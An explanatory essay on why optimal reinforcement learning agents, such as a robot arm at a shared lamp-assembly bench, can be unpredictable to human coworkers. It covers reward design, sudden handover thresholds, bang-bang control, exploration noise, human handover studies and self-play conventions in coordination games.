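# Why optimal reinforcement learning agents can be unpredictable to the people who work beside them

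## What do "optimal" and "predictable" mean here?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers have used it to make robots walk and to build an exceptionally skilled backgammon program. A person who works beside such an agent needs it to do its task well, but also needs to know what it will do next. An agent can do its task as well as the task allows and still be hard for that person to predict. How often that happens, and why, depends on what "optimal" and "predictable" mean, and researchers use "predictable" in several senses.

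### A robot, a worker and a bench of lamps

For example, a robot arm and a worker might assemble table lamps at one bench. The worker wires the bases and the robot fits the shades. Time is divided into steps of a few seconds. At each step the robot receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, which covers which lamps are ready, what the gripper holds and where the worker's hands are. The robot then performs an *action*, such as reaching for a shade. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is always a single number, in this case one point for every finished lamp. Sutton and Barto (2018) define this loop formally in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. A Markov decision process is a task of this form in which the state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

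The robot's aim is to maximise the *return*, the total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. With γ = 0.9, a lamp finished in the next step counts as 1, one finished a step later as 0.9, and one finished at the tenth step as about 0.39. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action per state, or give each action a probability.

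An example adapted from an exercise in the same chapter illustrates these terms. One shade lies on the bench within the robot's reach. The robot can fit it, which finishes one lamp at once, and then spend a step returning to its starting position. Or it can turn away to a rack, pick up two shades, and finish two lamps in the following step. Either way, it faces the same choice again every two steps, forever. Always using the bench shade gives a return of 1/(1 − γ²). Always going to the rack gives 2γ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 those come to 5.26 and 9.47, so the optimal robot always goes to the rack, even though it could finish a lamp immediately.

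The *action value* of a move is the expected return from making that move now and following the policy afterwards. For a robot that otherwise always goes to the rack, turning to the rack has the value 9.47. Fitting the bench shade just once, and then going back to the old habit, has the value 1 + 0.81 × 9.47 = 8.67. An *optimal policy* picks an action with the highest value in every state, where the values themselves assume optimal behaviour from then on. The Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties these values together:

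q*(s, a) = E[R + γ · max q*(s′, a′)]

The best achievable value of action *a* in state *s* is the expected reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action *a′* in whatever state *s′* follows.

As Sutton and Barto point out, an agent that has these values can act optimally without looking ahead or knowing how its environment works. It compares 9.47 with 8.67 and chooses the action with the larger value. A worker who opened up such a robot to learn why it had turned away would find only those two numbers, which already summarize the rewards expected to follow each action.

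### Optimal for which reward, where, and with whom

Small changes to the lamp bench example can change which policy is optimal. At γ = 0.25, the bench shade is the better choice, with a return of 1.07 against 0.53 for the rack. At γ = 0.5, both options return 1.33, so either policy is optimal, as is any mixture of them. The reward matters too. If γ is 0.9 again but the robot loses a point whenever it turns away from the worker, a trip to the rack brings −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 per round, while the bench shade still brings 1, so the optimal robot stays facing forward.

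Changing the worker has the same effect. Suppose she pulls both lamps back for a check half the time when the robot turns to the rack. The trip then finishes one lamp on average instead of two, which is worth 0.9 per round, and the bench shade is again better. Formally, she is part of the environment, because Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as environment. A policy that is optimal beside one worker may be poor beside another, so a claim that a robot is optimal is incomplete without the reward, the environment and the partner.

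Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. The advice suits chess, but a colleague at a shared bench mostly experiences how the robot works, and a reward that counts only lamps gives the robot no reason to prefer a movement she can anticipate over one she cannot. Designers can include manner in the reward if they think of it, and the textbook's own examples are less strict than its advice. A pick-and-place arm gets a small penalty for jerky motion, and a can-collecting robot might lose points when somebody yells at it.

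Few real agents are optimal. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation exactly would take the fastest computers of their day thousands of years. Learning systems use approximations instead, which are best in situations that come up often. The backgammon program TD-Gammon may choose badly in a large share of all positions, because most positions never occur against expert players. So an odd move by a real robot may be brilliant or a mistake, and a bystander usually can't tell which.

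### Four senses of predictability

In the plainest, statistical sense, an agent is predictable if its next state is easy to forecast from its past states. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, and they measure predictability by the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next state given the earlier ones. This definition does not depend on what a person believes about the agent. They observe that ordinary reinforcement learning offers no incentive to keep the uncertainty low, and that many training methods push agents to randomise their actions so that they explore more.

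The other senses all involve an observer with expectations. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two of them by the direction of the observer's reasoning. Behaviour is *predictable* when it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, as when the worker knows that the arm is reaching for the left-hand shade and it follows the path she would have drawn. Behaviour is *legible* when an observer who does not know the goal can quickly infer it, as when she can tell from the first few centimetres of movement which shade the arm is reaching for. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) extends legibility from goals to whole policies, so that a legible agent is one whose actions help an observer tell its policy from the others it might be following.

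Behaviour is *explicable* when it is close to what would be best according to the observer's own understanding of the task. The worker need not have foreseen it, as long as it seems sensible given how she understands the job.

The terms are still not settled. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) complained of overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. They use "predictable" narrowly, for a plan whose opening steps leave few possible ways for it to continue. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) instead equates the most predictable path with the lowest-cost path to a known goal.

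Two routes of equal length lead round a pillar to the rack. The worker will find either one reasonable, so the robot's behaviour is explicable, but she cannot tell beforehand which one it will take. Chakraborti and colleagues describe the opposite case, on a grid where a robot can never step backwards. The direct way to the goal runs beside a wall that the robot's protruding arm might hit, so the robot goes round. An observer who has not thought about the arm sees a pointless detour. But after the robot's first step only one continuation is possible, so she can predict every remaining move even though the plan looks like a mistake to her.

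Legibility can conflict with both optimality and predictability. When two shades lie side by side, a straight reach is efficient and is what the worker would expect if she knew the target, but for much of its length it could be heading for either shade. A path that curves out early is less efficient but shows her the target sooner. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported their claim that legibility and predictability can contradict each other.

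Statistical regularity can exist without any of the rest. If a robot taps the bench three times before every lamp, people can predict the taps after one morning without knowing what they are for. Regularity does not guarantee useful work either. In the maze experiments of *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), a reward for predictable actions was not enough by itself to produce a proper policy. The experiments also needed an ordinary cost, so that wandering forever would have an infinite total cost.

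### A robot that never varies and still surprises

A deterministic policy takes the same action whenever the same state recurs, but someone who sees only part of the state may still find it hard to predict. Suppose the lamp robot's state consists of twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the gripper is empty, the third lamp is wired, or the motor is warm. That makes 1,048,576 states. The worker can see five of those facts, so she can distinguish only 32 situations, each covering 32,768 of the robot's states. In one of these situations, the robot may go to the rack on Monday and use the bench shade on Tuesday because the motor is a few degrees warmer. The policy has not changed, but the robot's choice looks arbitrary to someone who can't see the motor temperature and doesn't have the policy's table of states and actions.

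As Jarne Ornia and colleagues note, an agent that keeps repeating one trajectory can be forecast from past data with no error. But a deterministic policy produces a repeating trajectory only if its surroundings also repeat, and they rarely do at a bench where a person is working.

A long record of observation does not settle what an agent will do in a new situation either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows formally that when an observer has watched an AI system in one domain, several different internal models of the world may fit the record equally well, and these can imply different decisions elsewhere. The system is *weakly predictable* in the changed situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision as provably worse than another, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one. For example, if the robot is only weakly predictable when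 a new model of lamp arrives, the worker may be certain that it will not drop the shade on the floor but not know what it will do instead.

### The outcome and the path

People can often predict what a capable agent will bring about, even when they cannot predict its individual actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in a blog post, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines watching Garry Kasparov play chess against a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still lets him predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. In his second example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can confidently predict that they will arrive without being able to predict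 any of the turns. To do so, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the streets.

Readers objected that this is nothing special. One wrote in a later discussion thread, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, that anyone can predict that a long run of coin tosses will come out near half heads without being able to predict any single toss, even though a coin doesn't plan. Another, commenting on the original post, gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C, where one knows the temperature of the room but not when the heating will switch on. The thermostat seems the better comparison, because the room's temperature stays steady through the heating switching on and off in response to whatever disturbs it. The proportion of heads is steady only because chance errors average out, and a bent coin would shift it. If that is right, a system needs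 only a goal and changing circumstances, not great intelligence, for its outcome to be easier to predict than its actions.

In reinforcement learning, the optimal value of each state is unique, but there can be more than one optimal policy. In the tie at γ = 0.5, the return is 1.33 whichever action the robot takes, but an observer cannot predict its next movement. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) accordingly explains an agent's behaviour (which action it takes) separately from its outcomes (such as the next state or the expected return).

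Whether a person needs to predict an agent's individual actions or only the outcome depends on her situation. The passenger in Yudkowsky's car doesn't need to predict the turns, but a pedestrian about to cross at the next junction does. The situation of a worker with her hands on the same bench as a moving robot arm is much more like the pedestrian's.

### Where surprise can come from

In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) trace much uninterpretable behaviour to a gap between what a person knows about a robot and the model or plan the robot uses. They also cite differences in computing ability. At the lamp bench, there could be several more specific causes.

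- The reward that justifies a move may lie further ahead than the worker looks.
- The move may depend on a fact in the robot's state that she cannot see.
- Training with copies of itself, known as self-play, may have left the robot with signals that work only on another copy.
- Her picture of the task may differ from the one in which the robot's plan is best.
- The most efficient movement towards one object may coincide for most of its length with the movement towards another.
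- Several actions may tie for best, so that even complete knowledge of the task would not single one out.
- The reward may contain no term for her ability to anticipate the robot.
- Training may have left some randomness in the policy.
- The situation may be one that neither she nor the robot has met before.
- Or the robot may simply be wrong, because the values it learned only approximate the optimal ones.

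## Why would an optimal agent hand something over without warning?

An optimal policy picks the action with the highest value, however narrow the margin. When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in one of the robot's estimates can switch it to a completely different behaviour. The worker sees the robot go from holding a part to pushing it towards her, although nothing else in view has changed.

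### A threshold the worker cannot see

Suppose the lamp robot is holding a part that the worker will need at some point. In this invented example, keeping the part for now is worth 3. Handing it over earns 10 if she is ready to take it and loses 4 if she is not. From its sensors the robot estimates p, the chance that she is ready, so the action value of handing over now is

10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4

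At p = 0.49, handing the part over is worth 2.86 and keeping it is worth 3, so the robot keeps it. At p = 0.51, handing it over is worth 3.14, so the robot hands it over. The value of the robot's best option rises only slightly, from 3 to 3.14, but its behaviour changes completely because there is no action halfway between keeping the part and handing it over.

The worker knows whether she is ready, but she can't see the robot's estimate, p. It may have risen because she lifted an elbow, or because a camera reading was slightly off. The robot's choice can look arbitrary to her, as in the earlier motor temperature example.

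At p = 0.51 the robot hands over even though it expects to fail 49 times in 100, because the reward for success is larger than the penalty for failure. A designer who finds this reckless can raise the penalty from 4 to 20, which changes the value of handing over to 30p − 20 and moves the switching point from 0.5 to about 0.77. The robot then waits until it is more confident, but its behaviour still switches at a single point that she cannot see.

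Training on this reward does little to correct the robot's mistakes in close calls. If the true chance is 0.49 and the robot estimates 0.51, the mistake lowers its expected reward by only 0.14, but it determines whether a part arrives in front of the worker. If the estimate fluctuates around 0.5 from one step to the next, the robot may extend the part, draw it back and extend it again. An engineer could prevent this with two thresholds, starting a handover only above 0.55 and abandoning it only below 0.45. But an agent that maximises this reward has no reason to adopt such a rule, because the reward includes no penalty for changing course.

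### What a warning is worth

A third option would let the robot light a lamp or pause with the part in view, then hand the part over one step later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the delay reduces the handover's value by 5%.

If the warning leaves p at 0.51, it is worth 0.95 × 3.14 = 2.98, which is less than the 3.14 from handing over at once, so the robot never warns. If the warning raises p to 0.8, the handover becomes worth 7.2 and the warning is worth 0.95 × 7.2 = 6.84, so the robot always warns. It would also warn at p = 0.49, where it would otherwise have kept the part.

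A warning only has to raise p from 0.51 to about 0.522 to be worth the delay. It can be worth the delay even if it doesn't make the worker any readier, provided that her reaction shows the robot whether she is ready. Suppose she looks up and opens her hand if she is ready, and carries on working if she is not. The robot can then hand over the part in the 51% of cases where that earns 10, and keep it in the other 49%, which earns 3. The expected value is then 0.95 × (0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 3) = 6.24, which gives the robot most of the gain it would get if the warning raised p to 0.8.

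So when the robot is unsure whether its partner is ready, giving no warning is optimal only if the partner in training does not respond to warnings. (Above p = 0.964, the partner is almost certain to be ready, and even a warning that guaranteed success would lose more reward through delay than it gained.) Many simple training partners do not respond. A simulated worker whose hand opens at random times, or who replays recorded movements, does the same thing whether or not a warning lamp lights up. Each warning the robot tries with such a partner lowers its reward by 0.16, so after enough practice it stops giving them.

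A real worker would have looked up when warned, so the robot's action value for warning, 2.98, is far too low for her, although it is correct for the partner the robot trained with. If the robot always takes the action with the highest value, working beside her will not correct the figure, because it never warns her and so never observes her reaction. The same calculation applies when an automated system hands control of a task back to a person, where a failed handover can do far more harm than a dropped part.

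In this example, the agent switches suddenly because it is optimal, and any agent that takes the highest-valued action will have such a threshold somewhere. It gives no warning because of the partner it trained with.

### Full force or nothing

The choice between keeping and handing over has only two options, but a motor can push with any force up to its limit. Even with this freedom, an optimal robot often doesn't move gently. In what engineers call *bang-bang control*, a controller only ever applies full force in one direction or the other. Mathematicians showed in the 1950s and 1960s that this is often optimal when the aim is to reach a target in the shortest time.

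Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, used this older theory to explain why reinforcement learning agents so often choose actions at the limits of what their motors allow. They considered systems in which the push *a*, a number between −1 and 1, has a proportional effect on how the state changes. A standard result, Pontryagin's maximum principle, then gives a condition that the best push must satisfy at every moment. With the terms that do not involve *a* left out, it must make

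k·a − c(a)

as large as possible. Here c(a) is the cost of the effort, and k is the amount by which a little more push would improve the rewards still to come. If effort costs nothing, only k·a remains. Its graph is a straight line, and a straight line is highest at one end, so the best push is +1 whenever k is positive and −1 whenever k is negative. A slight change in k from one side of zero to the other reverses the motor from full force one way to full force the other way. The cost of effort determines whether this happens:

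| Cost of effort | k = −0.1 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Size of the push | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Square of the push | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.45 | +0.55 |

If the penalty is proportional to the size of the push, as with fuel use, the optimal controller does nothing until k passes 1 and then pushes with full force. The best push grows smoothly with k only if the penalty is proportional to the square of the push.

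Seyde and colleagues then tested how much performance agents lose if they can use only the extremes. They took four well-known learning algorithms and a set of simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run and swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. The policy in such tasks is ordinarily a bell curve over all possible pushes, but the modified policy chose only between the maximum and the minimum. It generally performed about as well as the original, with exceptions such as tasks that penalised effort. The ordinary agents also drifted towards the extremes, most clearly in the walking and running tasks. In the cart task, where the reward penalises effort, the agent swung the pole up with full force and then balanced it with pushes close to zero.

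These agents did what earned them reward, since most of the tasks didn't penalize effort. Maximizing a reward that counts finished lamps and discounts delay is close to a shortest-time problem, and that reward doesn't penalize effort either. Under it, a robot arm's best reach will tend towards full acceleration followed by full braking.

A penalty on effort can soften the movement, but it also interferes with learning. Seyde and colleagues tested agents on versions of the tasks with rare rewards and a penalty on effort. The ordinary agents learned to save effort by hardly moving, so they never found the rewards and ended with a return of zero. The agents restricted to full force solved the tasks because they could not use less force. On the four-legged robot, penalties made the movement smoother but could reduce performance on the original reward.

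Bang-bang control makes an agent abrupt, but not necessarily unpredictable. An arm that always starts at full acceleration startles people at first, but they get used to it within a week. A real arm's inertia also hides some of the switching by smoothing the motion. The agent is hard to predict mainly near k = 0, where the direction of the push depends on a quantity that bystanders can't observe.

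### Jitter, and how to smooth it

Real robots running learned policies also tremble, but for a different reason. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) attributes this to policies that are overly sensitive to changes in their input state. Two almost identical sensor readings produce noticeably different actions, so ordinary sensor noise makes the robot shake visibly.

Engineers describe this sensitivity with a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between a change in the action and the change in the state that caused it. A small constant guarantees that similar states lead to similar actions. The choice at p = 0.5 has no finite constant, because an arbitrarily small change in p can switch the agent from one action to the other.

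Designers lower the constant mainly by building the limit into the structure of the neural network or by adding a penalty during training for acting differently in similar states. Kwak and Hwang (2026) took the penalty approach in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*. Their network learns to predict, from each state, what the policy will do in the next one. Training penalises the policy for departing from that prediction and for sudden changes in the rate at which its actions change.

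They measured smoothness with a score that rises when the actions contain more rapid oscillation. Across six simulated tasks, their method lowered the score by an average of 43.3% with one common training algorithm and 27.9% with another. In a simulated reaching task with a robot arm, it also reduced the average distance between the hand and its target from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres.

These results help to distinguish optimal behavior from the faults of imperfect learning. If the shaking had been part of an optimal policy, removing it would have lowered the return. For a simulated two-legged walker, the oscillation score fell by 80% and the average return rose from 2,654 to 3,128, although returns varied widely between runs. In that case the shaking looks like a fault of imperfect learning. For a one-legged hopper, the score fell by 89.5% and the return fell from 2,902 to 2,691. Kwak and Hwang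 think the method smoothed too much in situations that called for quick changes. They also note that a single limit on sensitivity for all situations can rule out the optimal policy.

A person may not be able to anticipate what a robot will do even if its policy is smooth. An arm can move smoothly towards someone and still arrive when she is not expecting it. In this method, the robot's own network makes the prediction with access to the robot's full state, and all of the tests took place in simulation without human observers.

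### Randomness left over from training

An agent that always takes the action it currently considers best may never discover a better one, so training methods make agents explore. Some add a bonus to the reward for keeping the policy random. The bonus is a weight, α, multiplied by the policy's *entropy*, which measures how uncertain its next action is. For a single choice between keeping the part, with value 3, and handing it over, with value Q, the policy that maximises reward plus bonus hands over with probability

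e^(Q/α) / (e^(Q/α) + e^(3/α))

With α = 0.5, the probability of handing over is about 43% at p = 0.49 and 57% at p = 0.51, so it now rises gradually around p = 0.5 instead of jumping. At p = 0.8, where handing over is worth 7.2, the probability is above 99.9%. The choice is therefore most random when the two options are nearly equal in value.

The slope does not help the worker, because she sees only one handover or refusal at a time, not a probability of 57%. Even if she knew p exactly, she could no longer predict which it will be. The randomness lowers the robot's average reward only slightly, from 3.14 to 3.08 at p = 0.51.

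A cruder method makes the agent choose at random in a fixed share of steps, say one in ten. With two actions available, half of those choices go against the robot's own estimates, which is 5% of all steps, however clear the case. At p = 0.05, when the worker is almost certainly busy and handing over is worth −3.3, the robot would still hand her the part in one of every twenty such steps.

Neither kind of randomness is optimal for the original reward. In a task where the robot sees the full state, some deterministic policy always does at least as well. Engineers can switch the randomness off after training by making the robot always take its most probable action, but this brings back the cliff at p = 0.5. A robot that keeps learning beside people must still explore sometimes.

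### The timing of a handover

Several research groups have studied how people respond to robots that hand them objects. Only one of the robots described here, which served coffee mugs, learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning, and engineers programmed the others. The experiments with programmed robots can therefore show how people respond to the kind of handover that a simple reward would favour, but not how often a trained agent would produce it.

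*Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers* (Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu, 2015) begins with a study of people. Eight pairs unloaded a dish rack, one person passing plates and cups to the other. In half of the trials, the receiver also had to match patterns on the dishes to places on a shelf. The givers slowed down in response to this extra work and, if that was not enough, waited. Across 96 of these trials they paused 79 times, most often with the next dish already in hand, held close to the body. That pause resembles a warning, because the receiver can see the dish coming and takes it when she has finished.

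The researchers then gave the giver's job to a robot arm with three styles of timing. The *proactive* robot fetched the next dish straight away and held it out whether or not the person was ready. The *reactive* robot did not fetch anything until the person had finished. The *adaptive* robot used a camera to classify what the person was doing, and slowed down or waited if she had spent more than 1.36 seconds putting a dish away, the average time the human receivers had needed when they had no second task. A machine learning program classified her actions by comparing her movements with the recorded pairs, but the robot's movements followed the same programmed paths in every condition.

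Twenty-four people each worked with all three styles, once with only the dishes to put away and once with an arithmetic problem attached to every dish. Without the arithmetic, the style made no significant difference to performance or ratings. With it, the proactive robot did best on every measure of team performance, including the time to finish the task, but got the worst ratings for fluency, intelligence, awareness and patience. One participant described holding a plate while working out the sum and "feeling like I have to pick up the next plate, so that was stressful". The reactive robot got better ratings but had the slowest teams, and the adaptive robot was rated as well as the reactive one while its teams worked faster.

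A reward for finished dishes alone would select the proactive robot, which did best of the three by that measure but was liked least by the people working beside it. It was also entirely regular, always bringing the next dish immediately, so this experiment is better evidence of a problem with timing than of one with unpredictability. The adaptive robot's rule has a hard threshold at 1.36 seconds, much like the switch at p = 0.5, but whether the robot waits depends on whether the person is still busy with a plate, which she knows.

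### Warnings, pauses and reaction times

Lighting a lamp helps only if someone notices it. Admoni, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication* that some shared tasks draw people's attention away from subtle signals such as a robot's gaze. They found that people followed the gaze cue more often when the robot deliberately delayed the handover. A program that optimised handover time alone would never have tried this, because it makes the handover slightly slower.

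A robot can also inform people through its posture. In *Exploration of Geometry and Forces Occurring within Human-to-Robot Handovers*, Pan, Croft and Niemeyer asked 22 people to hand a baton to a robot arm 24 times each. The arm began each trial either hanging down or raised as if ready to receive. When it was raised, the baton's side-to-side position and direction varied less. The researchers suggest that the raised arm showed people where the robot could reach. Adopting a posture in advance doesn't delay the handover, so an optimal agent would lose almost nothing by doing it. But it would gain nothing unless its training partner adjusted to the posture.

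In the same experiment, the robot pulled the baton away at either 10 or 20 centimetres per second, and doubling the speed nearly doubled the force on the person's hand. At the slower speed, the force peaked 147 milliseconds after the pull began, about as long as people need to react to a touch. At the higher speed, it peaked much sooner, before anyone could have let go deliberately, and several participants felt that the robot yanked the baton from their hand. The average peak force was 5.48 newtons, more than twice the weight of the baton. In an earlier study of people passing a baton to each other, the receiver's extra pull averaged only about 2% of the baton's weight.

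Pan and colleagues consider two explanations for this difference. People may have held on because they did not trust the robot to have a firm grip, or the robot may have pulled before they could respond. The effect of speed supports the second explanation, at least for the fast pulls. But the forces also fell steadily over the 24 trials. The researchers had balanced the order of the conditions across participants, so people must have been adjusting to the robot. Their ratings of its warmth rose over the same period and their discomfort fell. The experiment does not show whether they had come to trust the robot or had just learned when the pull would come.

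Another Disney study, *Fast Handovers with a Robot Character* (2019), looked at the robot's reaction time. Pan, Knoop and colleagues built a robot with a bear-like head and a soft hand that could match or exceed human speed, and found that people preferred human-level timing. According to SlashGear's *Disney Research Shows Off A Robot Character With Fast Handovers*, the study combined three speeds with three delays before the robot reacted. People preferred a short delay, similar to that of the human nervous system, to a long delay or none, and found the robot more discomforting when it reacted instantly. An agent that discounts future rewards gains nothing from such a pause unless the discomfort affects its reward or its partner's behaviour.

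### Getting used to a robot

If people adapt to a robot, much of the surprise may wear off. *Optimizing human-robot handovers* (Käppler, Mamaev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with more repetitions than earlier studies typically used. Forty people each received a cup from a robot arm 40 times, in four runs of ten. For half of them, the robot followed the same path to the same place every time. For the other half, a camera tracked the person's hand and the robot steered towards it, fixing its target once it was within 30 centimetres of the hand. In both groups, the robot set off only when the person held out a hand.

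Between the first and second runs, the time between a person first touching the cup and the robot releasing it fell from 0.67 to 0.38 seconds with the fixed-path robot and from 0.80 to 0.45 seconds with the hand-following robot. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the groups did not differ in how fluid or satisfying people found the handovers.

Trust and perceived safety did differ. In the second run, the average trust rating was 4.6 out of 5 for the fixed-path robot and 3.9 for the hand-following robot. The hand-following robot's average safety rating fell from 4.6 to 4.0 after the first run and recovered only partly, while the fixed-path robot's ended at 4.9. Käppler and colleagues had expected lower ratings for the hand-following robot because its path and end point are harder to predict. They also acknowledge that its intention might be clearer, since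 it always heads for the person's hand.

The hand-following robot shortens the person's reach. A programmer would call it the more considerate of the two, and an optimiser rewarded for reducing the receiver's effort would prefer it, yet people trusted it less. This is compatible with the good ratings for the adaptive robot at the dish rack, because that robot changed only the timing of its movements, while the hand-following robot changed its path. The hand-following robot's participants also had nothing to do except watch it come. Both groups were mostly people from one technical university, and a worker busy with a lamp might place more value on having a part come to her hand.

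The quicker handovers suggest that people can learn to work with a robot after about a dozen repetitions, even if its path changes. But both robots followed simple, fixed rules that people could discover by watching. A robot that changes its behavior based on a hidden estimate such as p gives people much less to learn from, and ten more handovers would not reveal the threshold at which it switches.

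### A robot that learned to hand over mugs

Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023), in *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, put the person's comfort into the reward. Their robot arm handed a mug to someone who then placed it under a coffee machine. The robot could turn the handle to three different angles, stop at one of two distances and take either 5 or 8 seconds, which makes twelve combinations. It learned which to choose with a *bandit* algorithm, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each decision stands alone and has no effect on later states. The reward for each handover was an average of three scores between 0 and 1:

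R = ⅓ (mental comfort + physical comfort + robot's energy saving)

The robot had to infer mental comfort from behaviour. The score was higher if the person started moving soon after the robot did and kept her head turned towards the mug. Physical comfort depended on how close her wrist and elbow came to the limits of their movement.

Twelve people each took part in 50 handovers. The robot tried every combination once, then favoured those with good results but occasionally returned to those it had tried less often. It took an average of 21 handovers, or about seven minutes, for at least two of the three settings to settle on what the person later said they preferred. The robot found the preferred distance for nine people, the preferred speed for nine and the preferred angle for seven. The median reward was 10.6% higher with the learned combination than in the other handovers.

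Afterwards, participants rated their comfort at 4.2 out of 5 on average. Their scores on a standard trust questionnaire were 17.8% above the published average, but that average came from other people working with other robots. The experiment had no comparison group, so the higher scores are weak evidence that including comfort in the reward increased trust.

Even with this reward, the robot remained somewhat unpredictable. During the last 25 handovers, the speed setting still varied more than the other settings, switching between its two values. Lagomarsino and colleagues conclude that speed mattered less to the reward. The two speeds earned nearly the same reward, so an algorithm that was still exploring had little reason to settle on one. The difference still mattered to the person waiting for the mug, which could arrive after five seconds or eight.

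The robot failed with two participants because of the signals it used to measure comfort. One woman forced herself to concentrate and performed every handover in the same way, whether or not she liked the settings, much like the simulated worker who never looks up at the lamp. Her behaviour gave the robot no information about her comfort, so it learned only how to save its own energy. The other participant's attention wandered, and he was slower to start moving, when the robot behaved in ways he found legible and predictable. The reward counted his relaxed inattention as discomfort, so the robot earned less for the handovers he could anticipate best.

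## Why do agents trained with copies of themselves confuse people?

The lamp robot stopped giving warnings because the simulated worker it practised with ignored them. A designer could use self-play instead, since a copy of the robot can learn to respond. In self-play, one learning program controls all the participants and improves them using the reward they earn together. The copies may well learn to signal to each other. One might dip its gripper before passing a part, and the other might open its gripper whenever it detects the dip. This works between the copies, but a human worker who sees the dip has no reason to hold out her hand.

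The dip is a *convention*, a regularity between partners that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Lifting the gripper or turning the wrist would have worked equally well, and the reward does not favour signals that a person would understand, so which signal the copies settle on depends on accidents early in training.

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this success may not carry over to teamwork. In a competitive game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent does at least as well when a real opponent makes mistakes. In their example, the agent picks a move that guarantees it 3 points and gets 7 because the person replies badly. In the cooperative version, the agent picks a move that would earn the team 8 points if its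 human partner replied perfectly, but the partner replies differently and the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem of arbitrary conventions to a game with ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever. They score that lever's points if they choose the same one, and nothing otherwise. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

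Suppose an agent starts out pulling levers almost at random, but by chance pulls lever 4 slightly more often than the others, 12% of the time. Lever 4 pays 1 point if both agents pull it. The copy has the same bias, so pulling lever 4 earns 0.12 points on average, against about 0.10 for each of the other 1-point levers and 0.09 for the lower-paying one. Training shifts the policy towards lever 4, which raises that lever's average payoff because the copy now pulls it more often too. When the probability of pulling lever 4 reaches 50%, it earns 0.5 on average, and each of the others earns less than 0.06. Eventually both copies always pull lever 4 and earn 1 point every time, the most the game can pay.

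Another training run, with a different chance bias, might end at lever 7. Choosing any of the nine 1-point levers every time is optimal when the partner is a copy. If the partner is a stranger who settled on one of the nine in the same way, the two players have a one-in-nine chance of matching and earn 0.11 points on average.

The 0.9 lever is the only one that two strangers can single out from the payoffs alone. If both reason this way, they earn 0.9 every time, about eight times what self-play agents earn with strangers. Self-play that maximises the team's score never settles on this lever, because an agent and its copy can always coordinate on a lever worth 1 point. That choice is optimal with a copy, but the agent gains only 0.1 points from it and loses most of the reward it could have earned with strangers.

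However, the value of the 0.9 lever depends on the stranger. A self-play agent never pulls it, so a player who pulls it with such a partner scores nothing. If some strangers pull the 0.9 lever and the rest spread themselves evenly over the other nine, the 0.9 lever becomes the better choice once more than about 11% of strangers pull it.

People would probably look for other clues, such as which lever is leftmost or painted red. Game theorists call an option that stands out like this a focal point. Hu and colleagues rule out such clues because they want to know what agents can achieve from the structure of the game alone. They call their problem *zero-shot coordination*, which means working with a partner that an agent did not train with and has no time to practise with.

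### Cooks who will not step aside

Overcooked is a video game about cooks sharing a kitchen. In the simplified version that Carroll and colleagues built, two players put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The players can see the whole kitchen but cannot talk, and in some layouts they easily get in each other's way.

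Carroll and colleagues trained one agent by self-play and another in a small population of similar agents, with copies of the best members regularly replacing the worst. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a program to imitate the players. A third agent practised with this program as its partner.

The self-play and population agents did very well with copies of themselves. With a second imitation of human players, built from games the agents had never encountered, their scores dropped sharply, and they struggled to match a program that only imitated people. Part of the drop came from the imitation's weaker play. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the imitation used in the test. The self-play agent scored far below that agent, so a weaker teammate does not explain the whole drop.

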